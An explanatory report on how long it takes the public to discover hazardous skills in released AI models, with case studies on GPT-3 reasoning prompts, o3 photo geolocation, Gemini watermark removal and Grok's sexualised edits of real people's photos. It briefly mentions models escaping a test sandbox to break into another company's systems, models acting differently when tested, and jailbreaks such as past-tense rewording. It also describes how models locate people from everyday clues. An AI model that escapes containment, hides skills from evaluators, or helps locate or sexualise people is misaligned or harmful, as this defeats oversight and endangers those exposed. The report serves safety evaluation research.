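# How long it takes the public to find dangerous skills in released AI models

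## What the lag is and how it is dated

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, code or images and can then attempt almost any task a user puts into words. Developers don't program its skills individually. They train the model, test it to find out what it can do, and release it, after which anyone with an account can try it on any task they like. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Occasionally, a user finds a skill that the tests missed. Some of these skills are hazardous, meaning they materially help a person, or the model itself, to cause harm.

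The discovery lag is the time from a model's release to the first public demonstration of a given skill in it. The lag arises from the exploration gap, the difference between what testers try before release and what all users try afterwards. It matters because anyone who finds the skill privately can use it before the developer knows to guard against it.

### How developers test a model before release

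Most testing takes one of two forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets a developer score different models on the same scale. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum, and a model can sometimes reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model on purpose and change their approach as they learn how it responds. The results depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and whether the model has tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk with any of these tests does not mean the risk is low.

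Either way, testers need some idea of what to look for. They usually get it from a ready-made list or from threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a model might contribute to a harm. An influential list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) has nine entries, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself. Companies tend to work from shorter lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that nine of them tracked between two and four areas of risk, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. It also scored each policy on whether it committed the company to any process for finding risks outside its list, and no company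 got more than 10 per cent. The scores cover only what the policies promise, and a company may well explore more than that, but the policies don't oblige it to.

If a new model fails a hundred tasks in weapons chemistry, its developer learns something about its ability in that field but almost nothing about whether it can identify an anonymous author from her prose style. The result offers a little evidence about other skills, because skills tend to rise and fall together. But *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) showed that average performance can be a very poor guide to any one skill. The general performance of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 improved smoothly as the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) increased, but its arithmetic improved abruptly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions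 right less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

There is also a logical difficulty, even for skills on the list: tests can show that a model has a skill but cannot prove that it lacks one. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the think tank CFG, gives the example of lying. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie. If it lies in none, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Skills on no list are not tested at all, and testers do not know how many such skills there are. The explainer compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs are hidden.

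### The unexpected capabilities problem

The name comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by a large group from universities, think tanks and AI companies for governing the most capable models. It defined the problem as the tendency of dangerous capabilities to arise unpredictably and undetected, both during a model's development and after its release.

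Their case has three parts. They pointed to skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as addition did in GPT-3, though they acknowledged that researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. They argued that the set of tasks a model might be good at is so large that testing all of them is "nearly impossible". And they noted that a model's abilities keep changing after release, because users train it further on their own data, connect it to search engines and other software, or find better ways of phrasing a request. The last two points do not depend on sudden jumps, so someone who rejects the first can still accept that a complete test on release day, if one existed, would soon be out of date.

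The proposal's evidence was mostly examples. Years after GPT-3 became available, users found that it malfunctioned when given the string "solidgoldmagikarp". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that a developer must deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of what it can do. He knows the business, but he also has a commercial interest in releasing models. The examples show that late discovery happens, but not how often it happens or how many late discoveries are hazardous.

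Shevlane and colleagues made much the same point that year from the perspective of test designers. They wrote that nobody can fully anticipate before release how a model will behave among real users, who may put it to new uses or prompt it in new ways. They listed "unknown threat models" among the limits of evaluation, along with what they called capability overhang, meaning skills a model already has that the research community has not noticed. Both groups built on Ganguli and colleagues, who had argued a year earlier that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply the right input.

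Testing with more time and more curiosity must narrow the exploration gap, but it cannot close it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) asks outside testers to bring a "searching attitude", trying to find the upper limit of a model's abilities as well as to break it, and proposes at least six months of outside scrutiny for the most capable models. OpenAI had also evaluated GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But a test team is small and will probably miss a behaviour that turns up once in a great many queries. Users also differ from testers in their languages, jobs, software and motives, so hiring more testers of the same sort helps less than the headcount suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and a model that behaves differently under test can fail to show a skill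 however large the team is.

### Four dates

To measure a lag at all, one has to fix some dates, and a case of late discovery has four that matter.

The **release** is the first day the general public could use the model, by signing up or downloading it. Many models go to selected customers first. The record should also include that earlier date, because preview users can find dangerous skills too, but it does not replace the public release date.

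The **first public demonstration** is the day on which someone first published checkable evidence that this particular model has this particular skill. Rumours and findings that stay in a company's files do not count. The evidence should also show that the skill is hazardous, not merely clever. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as hazardous when it materially weakens an obstacle on some credible path to harm. A model's ability to write fluent propaganda, for instance, does little for a person with no audience.

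This date marks the earliest demonstration that anyone has located, so a better search can move it back. People who find a skill in order to abuse it also have good reason to keep quiet. The lag is therefore an upper limit on how long it took anyone to find the skill. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they know that an infection happened but not exactly when. They call it censoring, and *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists it as one of the three main biases in measuring delays.

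**Wide notice** is the day the finding spread beyond specialists. Two careful people could easily date it weeks apart, so a workable rule is to take the earlier of the first report in a general news outlet and the first official statement. The **response** is the first act by the developer or a government that changed what people could do with the model, such as a new filter, a withdrawal of access or a legal order. An expression of concern does not count. Some cases have no response, which is worth recording.

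A hypothetical model goes on sale on 1 March. On 10 June a student posts a demonstration of a hazardous skill, on 2 July a newspaper reports it, and on 20 July the developer adds a filter. The discovery lag is the 101 days from the sale date to the student's post. The 40 days between the post and the filter are excluded because they reflect how quickly the press and the developer responded, rather than how quickly the public found the skill.

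The discovery lag can also be negative, when a skill comes to light before the model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In such cases, the people exposed to the skill have no chance to find it first.

### Unforeseen, unguarded or unlocked

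Accounts of "hidden" AI skills often run together three events that have little in common beyond the surprise.

Sometimes no published list named the skill, and neither the developer nor its testers had thought to try it. The usual example is that GPT-3 performed better when users asked it to reason step by step, which researchers demonstrated many months after the model's release. Such discoveries are the direct evidence for the unexpected capabilities problem.

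Sometimes people had foreseen the skill, but the developer released the model without safeguards against its use. The developer may have judged the skill too weak to matter, tested for it badly, or decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. In these cases, the public discovers that the safeguards are missing. The lag is probably short because users already know what to look for, so it is not evidence of how quickly they would find a skill nobody had imagined.

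Sometimes the public already knows about both the skill and the safeguard, and someone finds a way past the safeguard. This is called a jailbreak, and some are very simple. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, calls this difficulty the deployment safety problem. It is right to name it separately, because a jailbreak shows that a safeguard is weak and may reveal nothing new about what the model can do. Ganguli and colleagues describe a case that could be mistaken for the discovery of a new skill. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players worked out how to steer it to any subject they liked. This was an unexpected use of the game, but GPT-3's ability to discuss any subject was already known, so the players had got round a restriction.

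A skill was foreseen if it appeared in writing before the release, whether in the company's safety policy, a published list of dangers, or the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks. This test is imperfect because the entries are so broad. "Cyber-offence" has been on Shevlane and colleagues' list since 2023, so if the heading alone counts, no hacking skill has been unforeseen since then. It is fairer to ask whether anyone had predicted that level of skill in that model. The categories can also overlap. If a model refuses every request in some field, testers have little chance to see how good it is, and the first successful jailbreak may then expose a skill that no one had measured.

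### Two ways to get the number wrong

The average lag leaves out skills that nobody has found yet, however long ago the model was released. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains it with deaths from COVID-19. If a dataset includes only people who developed symptoms and died by 5 April 2020, someone who fell ill on 20 March is in it only if they died in less than 16 days. For someone who fell ill on 31 March, the limit is 5 days. Because slower deaths are missing, the average time from symptoms to death looks shorter than it is.

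The same thing happens with models. Suppose developers release two models on the first day of every month for two years, each with one hazardous skill. Users find the skill after 2 months in one model of each pair and after 20 months in the other, so the true average lag is 11 months. On the first day of the third year, a researcher gathers every known case. She finds 23 of the quick cases but only 5 of the slow ones, because users have not yet discovered the other 19. Her average is 5.2 months, less than half the true average.

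Growth in releases makes the problem worse. If the developers had doubled their releases in the second year, in the same proportions, she would have found 34 quick cases and still only 5 slow ones, for an average of 4.3 months. The public would seem to be finding skills faster even though nothing about discovery had changed. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same effect early in an outbreak, when exponential growth means that a higher proportion of cases are recent.

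Statistical methods can correct for some of this, but they have two serious limitations here. First, unless researchers assume a shape for the whole distribution of delays, they cannot estimate what share of delays is longer than the period they have observed. Two years of cases, for example, cannot show how many skills take five years to find. Second, the standard corrections assume a random sample of completed cases, but the known AI cases are the ones that somebody thought worth publicising. A cruder safeguard is to give every model the same window, such as its first six months, and count the discoveries made within it.

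**The lag depends on which model's release it is counted from.** Suppose a company releases model A on 1 January 2024 and model B on 1 January 2026. On 1 March 2026, a user shows that B has a hazardous skill, and someone then finds that the same prompt works on A. The lag is two months counted from B's release and 26 months counted from A's. The shorter lag measures how quickly people explored a new product, and the longer one measures how long the skill had been available to anyone who knew how to ask.

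The longer count is harder to establish because someone has to test the old models, which outsiders can't do once a company has withdrawn them. An earlier model from a different company may also have had the skill. It is usually safest to read the figure as a minimum. Better elicitation, the craft of getting a model to show what it can do, further complicates the count. If A manages the task only with software that appeared in mid-2025, no user could have found the skill in early 2024, and the fair starting point is the software's release.

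Published figures do not all measure the same interval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well language models find and exploit software flaws, starts from the first system to reach a given level of skill, whether or not the public could use it. It then counts the months until a public system reaches that level, and until an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, does the same. At the lower of two standards of correctness, public systems caught up within 7 months on every task, and open-weight models caught up after about 10 months at finding and validating flaws. At the expert standard, public systems took about 9 months to catch up on those two tasks, and open-weight models took about a year. These intervals measure how long a skill takes to spread from one model to another. If users demonstrated expert flaw-finding in a public model on launch day, its discovery lag would be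 zero, but *SoK* could still count it as nine months behind the first system with that skill.

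## GPT-3: reasoning prompts found long after release

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users on 11 June 2020 through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) invited people to request access and help it explore "the strengths and limits of this technology". The company said it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate all the consequences (Gilbane, *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface*, 2020). June 2020 is a reasonable date to count from, although a private beta is a preview and OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021, because some people were already using an adapted GPT-3 in the game AI Dungeon by July 2020.

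GPT-3 was bad at problems that take several steps, such as school maths word problems. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that much of this weakness came from how people wrote their prompts. People usually included a few example questions with their answers. The Google team instead wrote eight examples whose answers included the working. This more than doubled the largest GPT model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and scored lower than they did with the usual prompts.

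"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also reports tests in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning steps, or wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary examples, so it seems to matter that the model writes the steps before it answers.

### "Let's think step by step"

Four months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They gave the model a question and began its answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out some working. They then gave it the question and the working, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced. For comparison, they also asked the same questions with a prompt that requested the answer straight away. They used twelve sets of problems and, for the main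 results, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002.

Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. On MultiArith, giving the model eight solved examples without working produced only 33.8 per cent accuracy, while eight examples with working produced 93.0 per cent, more than the phrase did.

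The phrase did not help on every test. It made little difference on two easier arithmetic sets, and on a test of common sense the score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent, but this gain disappeared when the final request for an answer was worded differently. The model then scored 54.3 per cent without the phrase and 52.3 per cent with it. The gain on MultiArith remained under the same rewording.

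Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith and found that the wording mattered a good deal. The model scored 57.5 per cent with "Let's think" and 18.8 per cent with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about what it scored with no phrase at all.

### Counting from two different models

The 78.7 per cent score came from text-davinci-002, a later model than the one OpenAI opened to users in 2020. OpenAI described it as the latest version of GPT-3, and Analytics India Magazine dated its announcement to 15 March 2022. According to a reply in OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, its training data ran up to June 2021. OpenAI later classed it as GPT-3.5.

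The phrase appeared 23 months after GPT-3's release in June 2020, but only a little over two months after text-davinci-002 came out in March 2022. The shorter gap doesn't show that users quickly find skills nobody has imagined, because Wei and colleagues had published their method about six weeks before text-davinci-002 came out. Anyone who had read their paper could have tried the method on the first day.

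The longer figure has a different fault, because it joins one model's release date to another model's score. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MultiArith, where the phrase raised its accuracy from 3.3 per cent to only 19.0 per cent. Eight worked examples raised it to 44.3 per cent. So the 2020 model did have a skill that its users had mostly missed, but these scores are too low to support the claim that it could solve four in five of these problems for two years before people noticed.

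In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak makes a milder version of this claim. He counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the paper by Wei and colleagues, and suspects that reliable evaluation before release may not be possible. The case supports his general point, since a rise from 3.3 to 44.3 per cent is a large one to miss. But 19 months overstates the delay, because someone had already found the trick before Wei and colleagues published.

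### The hobbyists of 2020

Gwern, an independent writer who experimented heavily with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, credits early users of the API and of AI Dungeon with discovering reasoning prompts that July. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, the model failed at simple multiplication when players asked for the answer, but they could get it to succeed by inventing a character and having the character work through the problem aloud. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and academic groups then rediscovered it several times under other names.

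Gwern was a participant and wrote this page later, so it needs support from other sources. The best is Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which appeared in February 2021, nearly a year before anyone had a reason to argue over who was first. They noted that people were sharing successful techniques mainly on blogs and social media, and they cited two sets of posts from 2020 that led GPT-3 through maths problems in steps.

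In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Zachary Robertson (2020) got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first had it break the task in two, then used one copy of the model to pick out the first item and another to keep the running total. It struggled with large sums, and he nearly gave up several times. A reader who pasted in his opening question got a readable but unhelpful answer. Another reader warned that the demonstrations people shared would tend to be the ones that hid how much of the work the human had done, but saw only a little of that here. The post is a public demonstration with transcripts, so it meets the standard for a first discovery, but nobody could have told from it how good the model was.

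The month is less certain than the year. An episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) credits anonymous posters on the forum 4chan with the discovery and dates it to "late 2020". Whatever the exact month, the hobbyists were first by 13 to 18 months.

Reynolds and McDonell also published a one-line version, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure its effect. In their printed example, GPT-3 splits the problem into steps but gives the square of the square of 3 as 27 instead of 81. Fifteen months later, Kojima and colleagues tested the sentence on text-davinci-002, which scored 72.2 per cent on MultiArith, close behind its score with their own prompt.

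| What someone showed | When | Lag from GPT-3 (June 2020) | Lag from text-davinci-002 (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists lead the model through steps by hand | July to late 2020 | 1 to 6 months | Known before release |
| One-line instruction, unmeasured (Reynolds and McDonell) | February 2021 | 8 months | Known before release |
| Worked examples, measured (Wei and colleagues) | January 2022 | 19 months | Known before release |
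| One-line instruction, measured (Kojima and colleagues) | May 2022 | 23 months | 2 months |

Under the definition of discovery lag, the first row gives the lag for step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. The 19 and 23 months are how long it took someone to turn a known trick into measured results that other researchers would act on.

### A picture trick and a broken string

Hobbyists found another prompt trick in 2021 while making pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They steered an image generator towards a high CLIP score and noticed that adding "unreal engine" to the caption made the results look much better. Unreal Engine is software for building video games, and its name presumably appears on the web beside a lot of polished 3D artwork. OpenAI had released CLIP in January and the trick was circulating by early summer, so this lag lasted only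 months. Anyone could see the improvement at a glance, unlike a rise in arithmetic scores.

The string "solidgoldmagikarp" took far longer to find. In February 2023, 32 months after GPT-3 opened, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT models behaved strangely when asked to repeat it. Some dodged the request and some gave a different word. These models read and write using a fixed list of text fragments called tokens. The likely cause is that the string, a Reddit username, was on the list but hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the models had learned almost nothing about it. Much of the testing was on later versions of GPT-3, so 32 months is an upper limit. The pair found the string, which exposed a fault rather than a skill, while studying how the model arranges its vocabulary. Ordinary users would have had no reason to type it.

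### Why it took so long

Few people were looking. OpenAI (2020) had received "tens of thousands of applications" for the API by late September 2020, but not all applicants had become users. The most inventive users were gamers and bloggers, who mostly shared their findings with each other. Researchers usually copied the question formats from OpenAI's original paper.

Those formats hid the skill. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that a model has no room to work anything out if it must give its verdict in the first word. GPT-3 could write down intermediate steps only in its output. Gwern guesses that it didn't do so unprompted because it had learned to imitate ordinary prose, in which people seldom show their working. Writing the steps out makes each one easier, and a modest improvement per step can look like a new ability. A model that gets each of five steps right 90 per cent of the time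 solves the whole problem about 59 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent a step it solves 95 per cent.

This shortfall is called the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what better methods would draw out. OpenAI's own published results had one. On French-to-English translation with no examples, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 22.4 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations. Reynolds and McDonell replaced OpenAI's wording with little more than the names of the two languages and a colon, and the score rose to 33.3. That beat the 27.9 they got by giving the same model ten examples in OpenAI's format. OpenAI had thought to test translation, but the phrasing of its prompt led it to underestimate the model's ability.

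A wide elicitation gap means the public takes a long time to find a skill, because more users don't help much if they all prompt the model in the same way. It also leads people who give up to conclude wrongly that the model lacks the skill. Gwern (2020) was already reminding GPT-3 users in July 2020 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

School arithmetic is harmless, but the case bears on dangerous skills because the method is not specific to arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues used one fixed phrase for word problems, working out dates and keeping track of shuffled objects, and it helped with all of them. If a hazardous task also takes several dependent steps, a test that forces an immediate answer will probably understate the model's ability in the same way. The error also grew with model size. The phrase did nothing on the smaller versions of GPT-3, so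 a developer who tried it on a small model to save money would have dropped it.

The hobbyists posted their trick openly, yet more than a year passed before it reached the wider research community. A harmful trick that its finder kept secret could go unnoticed for longer.

Hazardous skills, however, get more deliberate attention than arithmetic did. A company worried about weapons chemistry will hire chemists, give them time, and try more than one format. For some harms, knowing facts may also matter more than chaining steps, and the phrase did not improve answers to common-sense questions. So the 19 or 23 months should not be treated as a forecast for a dangerous skill. But a low score from a single way of asking is still weak evidence that a skill is absent.

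### After the phrase became unnecessary

Developers responded by training models on step-by-step working, which Gwern says had become standard by 2023. IEEE Spectrum describes the approach as the basis of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which work through a problem before answering, even without a prompt like "Let's think step by step". The magazine dates the technique to 2023, a year after the Google paper and about three years after hobbyists began using it.

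The number of people experimenting with the models has also grown, from tens of thousands of applicants to the 700 million or more who now use the leading systems each week. Today, a trick as simple as a reasoning prompt would probably not stay within a few forums for a year. This is a guess based on user numbers, and it applies best to discoveries that need only a sentence. Most users still couldn't find a skill that appears only when someone connects the model to the right software or trains it further.

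The reasoning is also harder to inspect than it looked in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which deleting half of a model's written steps barely hurt its performance, which seems hard to reconcile with the earlier result about dots. According to press reports relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps. The hobbyists of 2020 could see on the screen what they had got GPT-3 to do and copy it for others. If models do more of their reasoning where users can't read it, users will have less evidence of why a prompt succeeded.

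## Photo location and image editing: misuse found within days

Reasoning prompts went largely unnoticed for well over a year, but in three later cases users found a harmful use for a new model or feature within days of its release. Given only a photo and a one-sentence request, OpenAI's o3 could work out where the photo was taken, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could remove its watermark, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, would redraw real people in bikinis or even less clothing.

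### Locating photos with o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), they were its first models that could work on a picture while reasoning about it. They could crop it, rotate it and zoom in, and search the web for what they found.

By the next afternoon people were using this to locate photos. *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (Hawkins, 2025) described users on X uploading street scenes, restaurant menus and selfies from outside bars, and often getting back the specific venue as well as the city. The request could be as short as "geoguess this", which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, typed after removing the location data from a photo. The Statesman reproduced his post of 17 April. The phrase comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations from Google Street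 View.

Most later coverage relied on a report in TechCrunch, a technology news site, comparing o3 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of May 2024. TechSpot (2025) relayed TechCrunch's finding that GPT-4o gave the same answer as o3 more often than not, and faster. o3 did better in one test, where it traced a purple rhino head on a wall to a bar in Williamsburg, while GPT-4o guessed a pub in the UK. But o3 made mistakes and sometimes got stuck in a loop. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* concluded that only the public's awareness of the skill was new.

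TechCrunch also pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for o3 did not address the matter. In the report, OpenAI (2025) tested whether o3 would refuse to identify a person from a photo. The model refused every ordinary request and 95 per cent of those designed to trick it. The report has no test of whether o3 would reveal a photo's location.

OpenAI's reply to TechCrunch had the same gap. The company said that visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and emergency response, that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and that it had added safeguards against identifying private individuals (statement printed in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*, 2025). Those safeguards protect a person's name, but a stalker usually knows the name already and wants the address.

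Users may not have been the first to show that o3 could locate photos. Two of OpenAI's launch examples, described in BGR's *ChatGPT just got mind-blowing computer vision powers like in the movies* (2025), required it to do so. In one, o3 had to name a bus stop and look up how often the buses ran. In the other, it had to list films shot at a place seen through a window. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* suggests that one of OpenAI's examples started the craze. The discovery lag for o3 is therefore zero or one day, depending on whether a promotional demonstration counts as showing a hazard. It probably should here, since people often post views from the windows of their homes and hotel rooms.

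### OpenAI had tested for this in 2023

The skill was older than the short lag suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which accompanied the first version of GPT-4 that could accept pictures, listed geolocation among its privacy tests. OpenAI warned that people could use geolocation to find someone who did not want their location known. The company judged the risk modest because the model usually could not narrow a location down further than the city.

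Other researchers had been locating photos with CLIP, OpenAI's earlier image model, since at least 2022. OpenAI itself had foreseen the skill in writing 19 months before o3. It is unclear why the 2025 card doesn't include the test. By then OpenAI was organising its main risk assessments around three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Photo location fits none of them, but neither does identifying people from photos, which the company still tested.

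The reassurance about cities was also out of date by 2025. In July 2024, *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes et al., 2024) published a collection of conversations in which people asked GPT-4V to locate photos, labelled by how precise a location each answer revealed. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025) later used the same photos to compare 25 models. The photos resemble those on social media, and about 85 per cent contain some text, such as a sign. GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o, placed 60 per cent of them within a kilometre of the right spot, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-4o and 37 per cent for o3.

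The low score for o3 is probably due more to missing answers than to poor guesses, since it gave no usable answer about a third of the time across the study's four sets of photos. It still named the right city more often, on average, than any other model.

The same study shows how much a model's measured accuracy can depend on the test photos. On two older collections of Flickr photos, GPT-4 Turbo placed only 22 and 16 per cent within a kilometre, which fits OpenAI's description of a model that can usually place a photo no more precisely than its city. On photos like those people post of their daily lives, it placed more than half within a kilometre. GPT-4 Turbo is a later model than the one OpenAI tested, so some of the difference from OpenAI's description may be real improvement.

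The lag from GPT-4V's release in September 2023 depends on how precise the location has to be. OpenAI published evidence of city-level location on the day of release. For more precise locations, the July 2024 collection sets an upper limit of about ten months, and an earlier demonstration may well exist. The public craze began almost 19 months after the release.

### How accurately the models locate people

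Viral posts tend to show the successes. The most useful controlled test is *Doxing via the Lens* by Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025). Doxing means publishing someone's address or other private details. The researchers used their own phones to take 500 photos around six Californian cities, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and gave the photos to 13 models. They also recruited 268 people with little or no experience of locating photos, who could search the internet.

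A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right spot, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise location data.

| | Gave a checkable answer | Median error of those answers | Share of all photos located within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 6.1 km | 13.8% |
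| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |

o3 was more than twice as likely as an untrained person to locate a photo precisely, though it still missed about six times in seven. When the researchers allowed it three guesses per photo, its success rate rose to 20 per cent. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, did almost as well as o3, so the new reasoning was not essential.

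GPT-4o's tiny median error is misleading because it answered so few questions. When Luo and colleagues then told it to work through the visual clues before giving an address, it answered 74 per cent of the questions it had previously left unanswered and placed 12 per cent of those photos within the legal radius. The prompt, which was much like the reasoning prompts of 2020, brought out a skill that GPT-4o had mostly not shown. It easily got past whatever had kept the model from answering, whether that was a deliberate safeguard or ordinary caution.

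The models used everyday clues, relying most on architecture and regional visual style but also on plants, light, licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins. Checking a selfie for a visible house number before posting it will not catch most of these.

Accuracy varies a lot with the place and with what accompanies the photo. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a test on photos from South Korea, the best model placed only 3.5 per cent within 100 metres of the true location. That standard is stricter than the Californian one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. When the photos came with revealing captions, o3 and Google's Gemini placed more than 45 per cent within a kilometre. A stalker viewing someone's account would usually see the captions too.

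Newer models can still work out where photos were taken. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested a purpose-built method on 525 ordinary photos. The method placed 26 per cent of them within a kilometre of the correct location using Gemini 3 Flash, and 17 per cent using GPT-5-mini.

The o3 case has no known date for a fix. OpenAI's statement described safeguards it already had, and GPT-5, a later model, still answered most requests for a location. In May 2025, Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated photo location as a strength of a model it had not explicitly trained for the task. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told the audience that the company was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do".

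There is a reasonable case for not restricting the skill, because journalists and rescuers also need to locate photos and the available safeguards are poor. Luo and colleagues tested five, including Llama Guard 4, a filter made by Meta, which consistently classified the requests as safe. Blurring the obvious clues left others in the picture, and instructions to refuse blocked harmless questions while letting risky ones through. But OpenAI has not published an assessment that weighs the drawbacks of restriction against the risk of stalking, and its 2023 judgement was based on a level of precision that its models have since exceeded.

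### Gemini and the watermarks

Google gave selected testers access to image output in Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, and on 12 March 2025 it opened the feature to developers generally, for free, through its AI Studio website. Users could upload a picture and describe the change they wanted. Within about three days, people on X and Reddit were posting photos from stock agencies such as Getty Images after Gemini had removed the watermark and filled in the area it had covered.

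TechCrunch reported the watermark removal on 16 March and found that Gemini struggled with some semi-transparent marks and with those that covered much of the image. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to remove watermarks. Google responded that using its tools to infringe copyright broke its terms of service and that it was monitoring the experimental release. It did not announce any new block in that response, so this case has no clear response date either.

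The refusals by Claude and GPT-4o show that other developers had expected requests to remove watermarks. Google had reason to expect them too, but it released the model without an effective safeguard. In 2017 four of its researchers, including Tali Dekel, had published a method for automatically removing watermarks from large collections of stock photos, along with advice on making the marks harder to remove.

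Whether Gemini's ability to remove watermarks was hazardous is less clear. US law forbids knowingly removing copyright information from a work to help infringement, and photographers lose income when people do. But dedicated websites already removed watermarks, and anyone competent with Photoshop could do it by hand. Gemini made the task a few minutes faster and reduced the skill it required, which may not have materially weakened an obstacle to harm.

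### Grok and the bikini pictures

The third case did far more damage. On 24 December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site, without needing the poster's consent, by describing a change to Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could also ask Grok for an edit in a reply to a post, and Grok would publish the result in the thread under the original photo.

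People were soon asking Grok to put women in bikinis, or to make their bikinis smaller or transparent. AI Forensics, a European research group, collected about 20,000 images that Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January, and found that just over half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Some appeared to be under 18. Reuters reported on 2 January that its journalists had counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during ten minutes of public requests to Grok. Grok complied fully with at least 21.

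Several outsiders then tried to estimate the total.

| Who counted | Period | Estimate | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content | Late December | A sample of Grok's public images | About 1 |
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | 6,700 an hour | About 110 |
| *The New York Times* | Nine days from 31 December | At least 1.8 million | About 140 |
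| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | Eleven days from 29 December | About 3 million | About 190 |

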